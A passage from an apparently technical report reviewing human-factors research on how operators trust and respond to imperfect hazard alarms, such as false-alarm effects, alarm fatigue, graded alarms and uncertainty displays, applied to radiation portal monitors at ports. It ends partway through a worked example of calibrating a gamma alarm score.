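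Misuse of a hazard detector means trusting it too much and following it when it is wrong, while disuse means trusting it too little and rejecting it when it is right. One officer can do both in the same shift, by giving a real alarm only a hasty look and later accepting a wrong isotope name from the handheld device without question.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

An operator can trust a detector's alarms without trusting its silence, or the other way round. *Compliance* is acting on an alarm as if the hazard were real. *Reliance on silence* (researchers usually write "reliance") is taking no precautions as long as the detector stays quiet. Joachim Meyer developed this distinction in papers published in 2001 and 2004. He predicted that PPV would govern compliance and NPV would govern reliance on silence.

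He reasons that each number is relevant to the operator at a different moment. When an alarm sounds, the operator needs to know how likely it is to be real, and the hazards the detector missed last month have no bearing on that. When the detector is quiet, its past false alarms have no bearing on whether it has missed a hazard. If a detector raised many false alarms but never missed a hazard, an operator who followed this logic would double-check every alarm and ignore the lane between alarms.

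Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction on 32 students in four groups of eight. Each student used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. Three of the groups had an aid that was supposed to announce failures, and the students knew beforehand which kind of error, if any, it made.

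| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| PPV | – | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| NPV | – | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Time to respond after a true alarm | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells failures from normal trials, with zero meaning pure guesswork.

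The miss-prone aid affected its users much as Meyer predicted. They responded to every true alarm, as quickly as the students with the perfect aid. They also watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95 per cent of the failures that the aid missed, but doing so made their tracking worse.

The false-alarm-prone aid did more harm. Its users took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, and they were worse at telling failures from normal trials than students with no aid. They also tracked poorly before any alarm sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid (a difference that could be chance) and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. Because this aid never missed a failure, its users had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent, but they apparently did. False alarms therefore weakened their reliance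 on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms.

The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so its users could be nearly certain that an alarm was coming and may have been looking at the gauge to get ready for it. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt it, because people who had prepared should have responded faster, and these students were slower. An officer at a port, where the long-run average was about one alarm per 300 conveyances, would have much less reason to prepare this way.

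*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, provides better evidence because none of the aids it tested had a perfect PPV or NPV. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and said whether they contained a 3, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each image, they saw a red or green light as advice. For half of the students, the PPV was 0.90 and the NPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. For the others, the NPV was 0.90 and the PPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers measured how far each light shifted a student's readiness to answer "threat", compared with trials that had no light.

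Changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance, as Meyer had predicted. But changing the PPV did affect reliance on silence (here, the green light). When the PPV was 0.75, students gave the green light no weight, although it was right 90 per cent of the time. Dixon and colleagues had suggested that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more easily than misses, but that can't be the whole explanation, since these students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so that any fault in the aid makes them less willing to trust its all-clear.

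Two other studies fit Meyer's prediction better. In the first of the chemical-plant experiments described below, people trusted the "all clear" light in every group where the NPV was high, however many false alarms they had seen. But the groups with the most false alarms also had the highest NPV, so the design could have hidden some loss of trust in the light.

The other study found that a lower threshold can even help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task similar to flight control and a traffic display with an alert that was wrong a quarter of the time. For twelve pilots, the alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms. For twelve others, it produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group tracked better (an average error of 245 against 274) and was far more accurate at detecting which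 aircraft would come too close (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), but responded about a second more slowly in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in detection, and they warn against assuming the same benefit when the PPV is much lower than the roughly 0.7 in their study. In some real systems it is well below 0.5.

On this evidence, how readily operators respond to alarms depends on the share of alarms that are correct (PPV), and misses do little to weaken that response. Researchers still disagree about whether false alarms also make operators trust the detector less when it is silent. A buyer who lowers the alarm threshold should therefore plan for slower responses to alarms, and perhaps for some unnecessary checks of vehicles that raised no alarm.

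### Alarm fatigue and the chance to check

*Alarm fatigue*, also called the cry-wolf effect, is the tendency to respond to alarms slowly or not at all after many false ones. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants, on when this happens. It cites an earlier laboratory study in which people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.39), but much more slowly when only 25% were.

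Participants worked in a simulated control room at a chemical plant. A container of product arrived about every ten seconds, and a red light marked the ones that the alarm system judged faulty. Participants could send each container for rework or let it pass, while doing mental arithmetic for another task. The alarm system always had a Pd of 0.8 and a Pfa of 0.4. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers to give different groups a PPV of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Participants practised with the system and then saw its true figures.

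| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Alarms ignored when most or many were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | With a PPV of 0.5 or less, 32 of 35 people left many alarms unanswered, and 16 of them ignored over 90 per cent |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | With a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, 2 of 32 people ignored more than half, and nobody ignored over 90 per cent |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | 3 of 60 people ignored more than 80 per cent |
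| 4 | 60 | Yes, but with a third task to do | With a PPV of 0.1, 3 of 12 people ignored over 90 per cent |

Being able to check alarms changed people's behaviour more than anything else. When they couldn't check, nearly everyone left a good share of the alarms unanswered if the PPV was 0.5 or less. When they could, most people checked nearly every alarm, even when nine out of ten were false, and almost doubling the time a check took made little difference. However, people ignored more alarms when they had extra work. In the fourth experiment, people with a PPV of 0.1 ignored most of their alarms, and those with a PPV of 0.7 acted on most of theirs without checking.

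Checking reduced how much of the arithmetic task participants completed. In the groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, participants in the second experiment completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first, where they had no checks to make.

A port resembles the last three experiments, since officers must resolve every confirmed alarm and have instruments to do it. Officers should therefore rarely ignore an alarm outright, and the risk should be greatest on busy shifts. But the experiments could not measure how carefully people would check, because every check revealed the truth automatically. At a port, the result depends on how well the officer inspects, and alarm fatigue could make inspections quicker and less thorough even though the log still recorded them as complete.

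### Lost trust or saved effort

Ignoring alarms can be a sensible strategy rather than a sign of lost trust. In the first chemical-plant experiment, it was often the best strategy available. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether the mistake was a miss or a false alarm, and they could not tell true alarms from false ones. With a PPV of 0.3, someone who ignored every alarm would be right 70 per cent of the time and would have more attention left for the arithmetic. Several people in that group instead responded to some of the alarms, on average 47 per cent of them. Doing this blindly gives the right decision only about 51 per cent of the time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that such people compromised because they were reluctant to disregard alarms altogether.

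Direct measurements of trust also favour the effort explanation. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, asked 56 participants how much they trusted the alarms and what share they believed to be real. The believed share correlated much more strongly with how often people responded (0.65) than trust did (0.35), and trust did not explain the link between belief and response. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and somewhat higher at 0.1, even though people responded to the fewest alarms at 0.1. Participants may have been rating how predictable the alarms were, since an alarm that is nearly always false is easy to predict. The sample matches the first chemical-plant experiment in size, average age and split between men and women, so this is probably another analysis of the same people rather than independent support.

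Wiczorek and Manzey also point out that their participants could not check an alarm against the raw data, so they had no chance to learn how the system worked. Trust may matter more when people can see what set an alarm off. The best evidence comes from a driving simulator, where two warning systems were wrong equally often but drivers behaved very differently with each.

### False alarms that make sense

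Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 on a simulated city route of about 27 minutes. One group of 16 had no collision warning, and another had a warning that sounded only for the five real hazards. The other two groups heard these five warnings and 12 more that they did not need, so 29 per cent of their alarms were real.

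Those two groups differed in what triggered the 12 extra alarms. One group received what Lees and Lee call *false* alarms, which sounded seemingly at random, 100 metres before or after anything of interest. The other group received *unnecessary* alarms, each of which coincided with something the driver could see but that turned out to need no action, such as an oversized vehicle drifting into the lane and out again.

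Drivers braked at 82 per cent of the unnecessary alarms and 35 per cent of the false ones, but this difference proves little by itself because the unnecessary alarms came with a visible reason to slow down. The real hazards allow a better comparison because all the drivers faced the same ones. In the four that developed gradually, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had received false alarms slowed down less and were more likely to swerve, much like drivers with no warning system. On a trust scale from 1 to 5, the unnecessary-alarm system scored 3.8, the accurate system 3.3 and the false-alarm system 2.5.

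The two groups with 29 per cent real alarms behaved differently, so compliance depends on an alarm's apparent cause as well as on the PPV and the effort of responding. However, the study was small and found no differences between the groups in the one sudden hazard at the end of the drive.

These results offer some hope for ports, where most alarms have a harmless but real cause. An officer who finds ceramic tiles in the truck learns that the portal did detect radiation, which should damage trust less than an alarm that nobody can explain. If so, officers should always hear what caused an alarm, even when a remote specialist resolves it, and agencies should work hardest to eliminate alarms with no apparent cause.

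The comparison is limited because the drivers saw the cause immediately, while an officer finds it only after an inspection. A vehicle that drifts into the lane could also have become dangerous, but tiles are never a threat. Tile alarms seem closer to what Lees and Lee call "nuisance" alarms, a separate type that drivers can predict but the designers never wanted. Lees and Lee did not test this type, but they expected it to help people understand a system while possibly harming its credibility. They also warn that even unnecessary alarms may become annoying with long exposure, and an officer hears nuisance alarms for years rather than half an hour.

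Understanding why a nuisance alarm went off does not raise the detector's positive predictive value. It could also make an officer too quick to accept the usual explanation for the next alarm, so the cause given to officers should come from a completed check.

### Following the detector when it is wrong

People also accept bad advice, even when they know that the detector makes mistakes. In the gauge experiment, students with the false-alarm-prone aid went along with 35 per cent of its false alarms, even though they had been told about the fault and had the gauge in front of them. Wickens and Colcombe cite other studies in which people kept using an aid that was right less than about 75 per cent of the time, although they would have done better to ignore it.

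The chemical-plant experiments show how over-trust can lead people to neglect evidence that would correct their mistakes. In the second experiment, anyone could find out for certain whether an alarm was real with an eight-second check. People whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 usually checked, and 98 per cent of their decisions about alarms were correct. When the PPV was 0.9, many people acted on most alarms without checking, and only 87 per cent of their decisions were correct. At a PPV of 0.7, the figure was even lower, at 82 per cent.

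The participants were also less willing to risk a miss than a false alarm. Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 is as likely to be wrong as acting on one with a PPV of 0.9, and both mistakes lost the same number of points, yet people checked far more often in the first case. At a port, this caution would help when a portal alarm sounds, but not when an instrument wrongly reports something harmless. An officer whose handheld instrument identifies a medical isotope already has a plausible explanation, and checking further would hold up the trucks in the queue. Before accepting the result, the officer should check whether the driver has had a recent medical scan and whether the radiation comes from the driver or the cargo.

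Operators who trust a detector too much can also stop looking for hazards while it is silent. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts. The crew had not noticed that its automated navigation system had failed, and the ship had been off course for a day or more. Lees and Lee found weak evidence of the same problem in their simulator. Among drivers with no distracting task, those with the accurate warning were slower to lift their foot from the accelerator than those with no warning, possibly because they were waiting for the alarm. Testing a hazard that the system missed would have settled whether they were, but Lees and Lee did not do this. By contrast, the students who knew that their aid missed failures caught nearly all of the failures it missed. They had good reason to check the gauge, since it failed on 32 of the 72 trials on which the aid was silent.

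At a port, relying on a detector's silence is normally sensible because hazards are rare. It becomes a mistake when the officer has other grounds for suspicion, because it ignores that evidence. In the earlier example of the truck, a tip had raised the chance of a hazard to one in 1,000. If a detector with a Pd of 0.9 stays silent, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. That is still 100 times the risk from an ordinary, unscreened vehicle when one in a million carries a hazard.

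### Missing what is rare

Operators themselves can also miss targets more often when targets are very rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to study this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in a simulated baggage-screening task missed four times as large a share of targets when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when 50 per cent did. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*. The searcher's own Pd, which the formula for PPV treats as fixed, can therefore fall with the base rate.

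Much of the effect comes from a change in how people decide. When targets are rare, searchers become less willing to report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer targets. They also decide sooner that nothing is there. In eye-tracking studies, they look directly at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Asking people to concentrate harder may therefore do little if they stop searching before they have looked at the target.

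*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when a target appears in at most one trial in ten. Researchers have found that radiologists and US airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because its search task was fairly easy.

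A portal's electronics have a fixed threshold and are not subject to this effect, but the people who examine X-ray images or search a container by hand after an alarm may well be. For them, the relevant prevalence is the PPV of the portal's alarm. If one alarm in 1,100 is real, targets are about ten times rarer than in the hardest condition of the baggage task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, which is closer but still higher. A portal that raised fewer false alarms would therefore save officers time and make the hazard less rare among the vehicles they search. Raising the PPV from one in 1,100 to one in 250 might still leave targets too rare for the second change to make a noticeable difference.

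Nobody knows how large the effect is for radiation alarms. An officer with a handheld identifier reads the name of an isotope on a screen instead of searching a cluttered image for a shape, so the eye-movement results may not apply. The tendency to stop searching early could still matter when an officer has to find the source.

### How far the experiments apply to radiation screening

Almost none of this evidence comes from people who screen for radioactive material. In their 2022 slides *Evaluation of Human Interaction with Automation*, Moussa, Solodov and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories wrote that "radiological security has received very little attention" compared with transport security and cybersecurity. They thought the security tasks with the most potential for automation were detecting anomalies, monitoring central alarm stations and adjudicating alarms. They also thought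 findings from other fields could be adapted if researchers accounted for the differences.

The most important difference between these experiments and work at a port is probably how rare real alarms are. The lowest PPV in the chemical-plant experiments was 0.1. Participants in that group would have heard about 42 alarms per 100 containers, of which about four were real, so they could learn the odds within 15 minutes. An officer at a port may hear thousands of alarms without a single real one. From experience alone, that officer would conclude that the PPV is zero, and none of these studies measured how people behave after years of such experience.

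The chemical-plant experiments also differ from port screening in that a miss carried no greater penalty than a false alarm. At a port, a miss could do far more harm than an unnecessary check, so even alarms with a very low PPV are worth checking. But the officer has to carry out every check, while the harm from a miss would fall mostly on other people. Skipping a check can therefore seem reasonable to an officer during a busy shift and still be a bad decision for the agency and the public. Professional duty, supervision and fear of blame encourage officers to check, and the student experiments had no equivalent of these pressures.

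Many of the groups were also small, with 8 to 16 people each, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The aids mostly gave a yes or no, whereas newer displays can grade an alarm by probability. The students also worked alone, while an officer can call a specialist who has not been hearing false alarms all day.

The direction of some effects should still carry over. People complied less after many unexplained or useless alarms in a gauge-reading task, a simulated plant and a driving simulator, even though the participants and measures differed. The numerical cut-offs transfer much less well. The change in behaviour at a PPV of about 0.5 depended on the points used in the chemical-plant experiment and on participants having no way to check an alarm, so an agency should not adopt that value as a target for its detectors. Where hazards are as rare as one vehicle in a million,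 portals could not reach that PPV anyway, and officers have to respond properly to alarms that are far less likely to be real.

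## Choosing how to show uncertainty to the operator

Most of the aids in those experiments gave only a yes or a no. Detector software usually produces more, such as a score for each vehicle and a list of radionuclides that fit the spectrum. A designer has to decide how much of this to show the officer. The table gives seven ways to present the same invented gamma alarm, and a display can combine several of them.

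| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no alarm | A red light | Officers can read it instantly | Weak and strong alarms look the same |
| Graded alarm | "Level 3 of 4" | Officers can give the most attention to the likeliest hazards | They may neglect the lower levels |
| Number | "About 10 in 1,000 alarms like this one are real" | Anyone can check it against later records | It depends on the base rate, and people easily misread it |
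| Verbal phrase | "Unlikely, but more likely than usual" | It needs no arithmetic | People interpret the same phrase differently |
| Picture | 1,000 dots, 10 of them filled in | The proportion is visible at a glance | Small differences are hard to see |
| List of candidate radionuclides | "Caesium-137 or cobalt-60" | It suggests what to check next | The true material may be missing from the list |
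| Reason for the doubt | "Too few counts" | It shows what would reduce the uncertainty | It takes longer to read |

A yes-or-no alarm suits a rule that applies to every alarm in the same way, such as CBP's requirement that officers resolve each confirmed alarm. The other formats are most useful when they change what the officer does next, for example by showing that a longer measurement would help.

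### A threat likelihood display for portal monitors

A *likelihood alarm* has several levels that show how probable the hazard is. *Designing Effective Alarms for Radiation Detection in Homeland Security Screening* (Sanquist, Doctor and Parasuraman, 2008) proposed this approach for the portal monitors at US ports of entry. In the paper's ROC analysis, the portals were good at detecting whether radioactive material was present, but no better than chance at telling threats from harmless radioactive cargo.

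Chance-level classification means a threat is no more likely to set off the alarm than a harmless radioactive load is. Suppose each does so 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that the load is a threat rather than tiles. If 100,000 harmless radioactive loads pass through the detector for every threat, about one alarm in 100,000 is caused by a threat. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because it changes both rates equally.

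As a remedy, Sanquist and colleagues propose a *threat likelihood display*, which classifies each signal by combining the gamma-ray energy spectrum with data on the type of cargo. Natural radioactivity is normal in a load of tiles, for example, but would be odd in clothing. They conclude that the display would reduce nuisance alarms and that the probability of an alarm being a true threat would rise to "potentially effective levels", which would make the alerts more credible.

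An invented example shows how large the gain could be. Suppose the spectrum fits the declared cargo in 95 per cent of false alarms but only 10 per cent of real ones. A top-level alarm, given when the spectrum doesn't fit the cargo, then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. If one in 1,100 portal alarms is real, about one in 60 top-level alarms is real. Officers would still have to check vehicles with lower-level alarms, because one in ten real alarms would appear at that level.

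Sanquist and colleagues modelled how well the portals classify signals and how often their alarms would be real. Their abstract mentions no trial in which officers used the display, so any claim that officers would respond better must rely on experiments from other fields. In 2014, US portals began to receive revised settings that also use gamma-ray energies, but these settings change when a portal raises an alarm, not how the officer sees it.

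### What graded alarms change

In one of the first experiments on graded alarms, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people an easy or hard tracking task and a second task with an automated aid. The aid had either two states or four (silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal"). *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reports that the four-state version improved performance on the second task when the tracking was hard, and did not affect tracking performance. *Alarm strategy and complexity* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared two-state and graded alarms at a workstation that imitated control-room alarms. It too discusses performance advantages of graded alarms, but its abstract gives no figures.

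An experiment on baggage screening suggests that the benefit may depend on the detector's accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked students to search X-ray images for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30 per cent of the images. Each student worked with an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the student's group. Each judged 100 images with a yes-or-no alarm, 100 with a graded alarm, and 100 with an "automated decision" mode that hid every image the aid judged safe.

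The table shows how grading redistributes the same information. Each entry is the expected number of images with a forbidden item, out of all images that received that message.

| Message | Aid right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no: "Danger" | 21 of 42 | 24 of 38 | 27 of 34 |
| Yes-or-no: "Safe" | 9 of 58 | 6 of 62 | 3 of 66 |
| Graded: "Danger" | 9 of 13 | 17 of 22 | 24 of 27 |
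| Graded: "Warning" | 12 of 29 | 7 of 16 | 3 of 7 |
| Graded: "Possible safe" | 7 of 35 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 9 |
| Graded: "Safe" | 2 of 23 | 2 of 42 | 1 of 57 |

With the least accurate aid, the yes-or-no "Danger" message has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50 per cent, meaning that half of these alarms are correct. Grading splits them into a smaller group with a PPV of 69 per cent and a larger one with a PPV of 41 per cent.

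Students using the yes-or-no alarm became better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as the aid became more accurate, but those using the graded alarm did worst when the aid was right 90 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid on its own and about 2.8 for students with the yes-or-no alarm. At the two lower levels of accuracy, the difference between the alarms could have been due to chance.

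Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate systems and yes-or-no alarms for more accurate ones. Only the advice for more accurate systems has statistical support, from six students per group. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one exclusion. The graded alarm's poor result at 90 per cent accuracy is surprising because it gave students all the information in the yes-or-no alarm. A student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had exactly the same advice. The extra levels must therefore have led students to use the advice less well, perhaps by encouraging them to overrule correct messages that expressed less certainty.

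The group with the 90 per cent aid rated the automated decision mode highest for trust, although most differences in trust could have been due to chance. But this mode would have hidden three of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images. Students in the 70 per cent group, where it would have hidden nine, called it unacceptable. Popularity with operators is therefore a poor reason to hide the detector's negative results, especially where a single miss could be very serious.

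Colcombe's own experiments are stronger evidence against expecting too much from grading. The first two are not independent of the Wickens and Colcombe study in the previous section, because they used the same two groups of student pilots. One group's alerts had equal numbers of each type of error, and the other's had more false alarms. Each pilot used both a yes-or-no version and a graded version, which showed red for an aircraft on course to pass within three miles and orange for a borderline case. Only half of the orange alerts needed a response.

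Colcombe expected pilots to delay responding to orange alerts and use the time to keep up their tracking. They did delay. In the group with more false alarms, they took 12.9 seconds to respond to conflicts that the graded alert marked orange, compared with 9.8 seconds for the same conflicts under the yes-or-no alert. But their tracking was no better during those alerts. In the group with equal errors, tracking was slightly worse overall with the graded alert (an average error of 282, compared with 265 with the yes-or-no alert). She concludes from all four of her experiments that graded alerts did not offset the performance lost by lowering the alarm threshold.

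A few seconds matter much less at a port, where the vehicle stops for inspection, than in a cockpit. The more relevant risk is that officers inspect less carefully after a middle-level alarm. Grading alarms also leaves their total number unchanged unless the agency stops responding to the lowest level, which would lower Pd.

### Which number to show

Several numbers can describe a detector's accuracy, so anyone who decides to show one has to choose among them. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three choices in *Not all information is equal*. Sixty students used a joystick to steer a drifting circle while an automated detector looked for a person in photos from simulated drones. They could not see the steering task and the photos at the same time, so checking the detector meant neglecting the steering. A person appeared in 30 per cent of the ten-second trials. Each student worked with a weaker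 and a stronger detector and saw the accuracy figures on the screen throughout.

| Figures shown | Values (weaker; stronger detector) | Silent trials left unchecked | Alarms reported without a check | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all results that are correct | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 32%; 58% | 10.58; 12.15 |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92%; 78% and 97% | 84%; 91% | 18%; 48% | 10.97; 12.22 |
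| Pd and the share of empty scenes correctly cleared | 87% and 69%; 93% and 89% | 38%; 60% | 33%; 55% | 9.93; 11.38 |

Students who saw Pd and the clearance rate scored lowest because they often left the steering task to check photos when the detector was silent. Those who saw PPV and NPV did this least. The format did not significantly affect how often students acted on alarms without checking, how accurately they found the person, or how much they trusted the detector.

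The likely explanation is that Pd and the clearance rate are useful only in combination with the base rate, which nobody had given the students. Du and colleagues treat the NPV, here 97 per cent, as the ideal share of silent trials to leave unchecked. This isn't quite right, because if silent trials all look alike, checking the other 3 per cent at random will find hardly any of the missed targets. Even checking every silent trial could gain at most 0.15 points per trial, so the best strategy was probably never to check. This makes the PPV and NPV group look even more sensible.

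The case against showing Pd is stronger at a port because the gap between Pd and PPV is much wider. An officer who reads "90 per cent detection" beside an alarm could easily take it to mean that the vehicle almost certainly carries a hazard, when the chance may be one in 1,100. However, the lowest PPV in this experiment was 54 per cent, so the results can't show how officers would react to a PPV of 0.1 per cent. Du and colleagues suggest that later studies test much lower base rates and use natural frequencies in place of percentages.

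### Whether people notice a better number

A displayed probability should be calibrated, but calibration alone may do little to change behaviour. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 online workers a model's probability of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers, who rated each loan and could change their rating after seeing the model's probability of repayment. Each participant judged 20 cases using one of five versions of the model.

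Calibration reduced the rain model's expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points and the loan model's from 6.4 to 0.6, but people's actions followed the calibrated figures only about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and their trust was no higher. This is not very surprising, because an average error of a few points is nearly impossible to notice in 20 cases.

People did follow the figures more closely when Nizri and colleagues exaggerated them. According to prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The researchers shifted the calibrated probabilities the opposite way to compensate. Their formula displays a true chance of 10 per cent as about 4.5 per cent, and 1 per cent as about 0.16 per cent.

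This would be a bad idea for a hazard detector. The study measured how closely people followed the number, and following it more closely doesn't make a decision better. An officer would see 1 in 640 when the true chance was 1 in 100. A supervisor who used the displayed figures to plan staffing or compare portals would get the wrong answer.

Accurate probabilities still matter because an agency can build them into its procedures. If a rule requires calling a specialist whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds a set limit, miscalibrated scores will trigger too many calls or too few, whether or not officers notice.

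Nizri and colleagues also summarise a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and the model made together. One important factor was whether the person had enough knowledge that the model lacked to make up for its errors. Port officers often have such knowledge, since they can read the cargo papers and question the driver. A confidence score is more likely to help if the display also prompts officers to use what they know.

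### Words, pictures and ranked lists

Verbal phrases are quick to read, but people interpret them inconsistently. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a comparison of verbal probability phrases and visual displays among intelligence analysts. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between the phrases than between the displays, but were inconsistent with every format. An agency that uses a word such as "unlikely" should therefore define it as a range and print the number beside it.

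Studies of graphical displays of uncertainty have had mixed results. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in which people identified soldiers as friend or foe with an imperfect aid. People used the aid more appropriately when the display integrated the probability rather than showing it separately, and when it used a random mesh pattern rather than a pie chart. Fletcher and colleagues put rings around simulated sonar returns to show the likelihood of a target, but people became no better at telling targets from noise.

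Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have run experiments on how specific information about uncertainty should be. The summary of *The Impact of Specificity on Human Interpretations of State Uncertainty* reports that they found pitfalls in both visual and numerical presentations, but it does not give the size of any effect.

The closest test of a ranked list of candidates comes from customer service. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose the right one of eight standard replies to each of ten customer e-mails. An AI system ranked the replies to each e-mail by how likely they were to fit. Half of the participants saw the likelihoods as decimals and half as traffic lights. The system put the right reply first for eight of the ten e-mails and second for the other two.

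The groups differed on three e-mails. The people shown decimals did better on two of them (51 of 53 correct on each, against 41 and 43 of 51 for those shown traffic lights). The people shown traffic lights did better on the third (45 of 51 against 35 of 53). Chance could explain some of this, since none of the three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about which e-mails contained the AI's errors. Task load did not differ significantly between the groups.

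Markus and colleagues give a plausible reason why the results went in opposite directions. In one e-mail, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which the traffic lights showed as yellow and red. The red light may have discouraged people from choosing the second reply, which was correct. In another, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43 and both lights were yellow, so people had reason to consider both replies. Colour bands make two candidates look more different than they are when their scores fall on either side of a cut-off, and hide the difference when they fall on the same side.

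The same thing could happen with a list of radionuclides. If technetium-99m scored 0.52 and iodine-123 scored 0.48, a colour change at 0.50 would make them look quite different. It would be safer to show every candidate that passes a tested limit, as a conformal prediction set does, and to group them by the action they require. An officer would take the same next step for either of these medical isotopes, so the uncertainty between them hardly matters. If the list contained both a medical isotope and an industrial one, the officer would need a further check to tell them apart.

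Officers can misread even a good format if colours and numbering vary between monitors. Tinker (2010), in *Standardisation of radiation portal monitor controls and readouts*, found that manufacturers used conflicting colours for gamma and neutron alarms and numbered the sensor panels inconsistently, and that third-party software could change the colours again. There was no provision for colour-blind officers or for workplaces that printed alarms only in black. Tinker warned that an officer could misinterpret an alarm and let a radiological hazard into the country. A graded display adds more colours, so it also needs to give each level in words or numbers.

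### Giving the reason for the doubt

In their review, Dreslin and Baweja argue that users benefit most when they learn why a system is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. They cite an assistant that pointed out cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each answer. Experts using it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases than they did with a conventional assistant. How well they revised the suggested labels depended on how relevant the arguments were. Dreslin and Baweja also propose interviewing analysts about such displays, but had not yet done so.

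When a radiation alarm is uncertain, the reason for the uncertainty can determine how the operator checks it next, such as by taking a longer measurement if there were too few counts or calling a specialist if the spectrum is unfamiliar.

More detail can also discourage people from checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it at different levels of detail.

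| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 25% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring each step made them search the web less, but neither improved their answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the scored steps felt they could judge the answer's reliability from the display itself. The three displays differed in appearance and in how they calculated uncertainty, as well as in level of detail, so detail may not be the only cause of these effects.

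Written medical answers are very different from gamma spectra, but the result is still a useful warning. A display that showed a confidence level for every peak could look so thorough that an officer skipped the handheld measurement. Specialists may need that detail, but an officer at the lane probably needs only the main reason and an instruction for the next check.

### From raw score to next check: one gamma alarm

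Suppose a truck whose papers list ceramic tiles sets off a portal, and the detection software gives the signal a raw threat score of 0.98. The figures that follow are invented, but the methods come from the earlier sections.

The first step is to calibrate the score. The agency has tested the software on signals that had already set off the portal, half of them from test sources and half from harmless cargo. Of the signals that scored about 0.98, 92 per cent came from test sources. The odds that such a signal came from a test source are therefore 0.92 to 0.08, or 11.5 to 1. Because the test signals were split evenly between the two groups, 11.5 is also the likelihood ratio.

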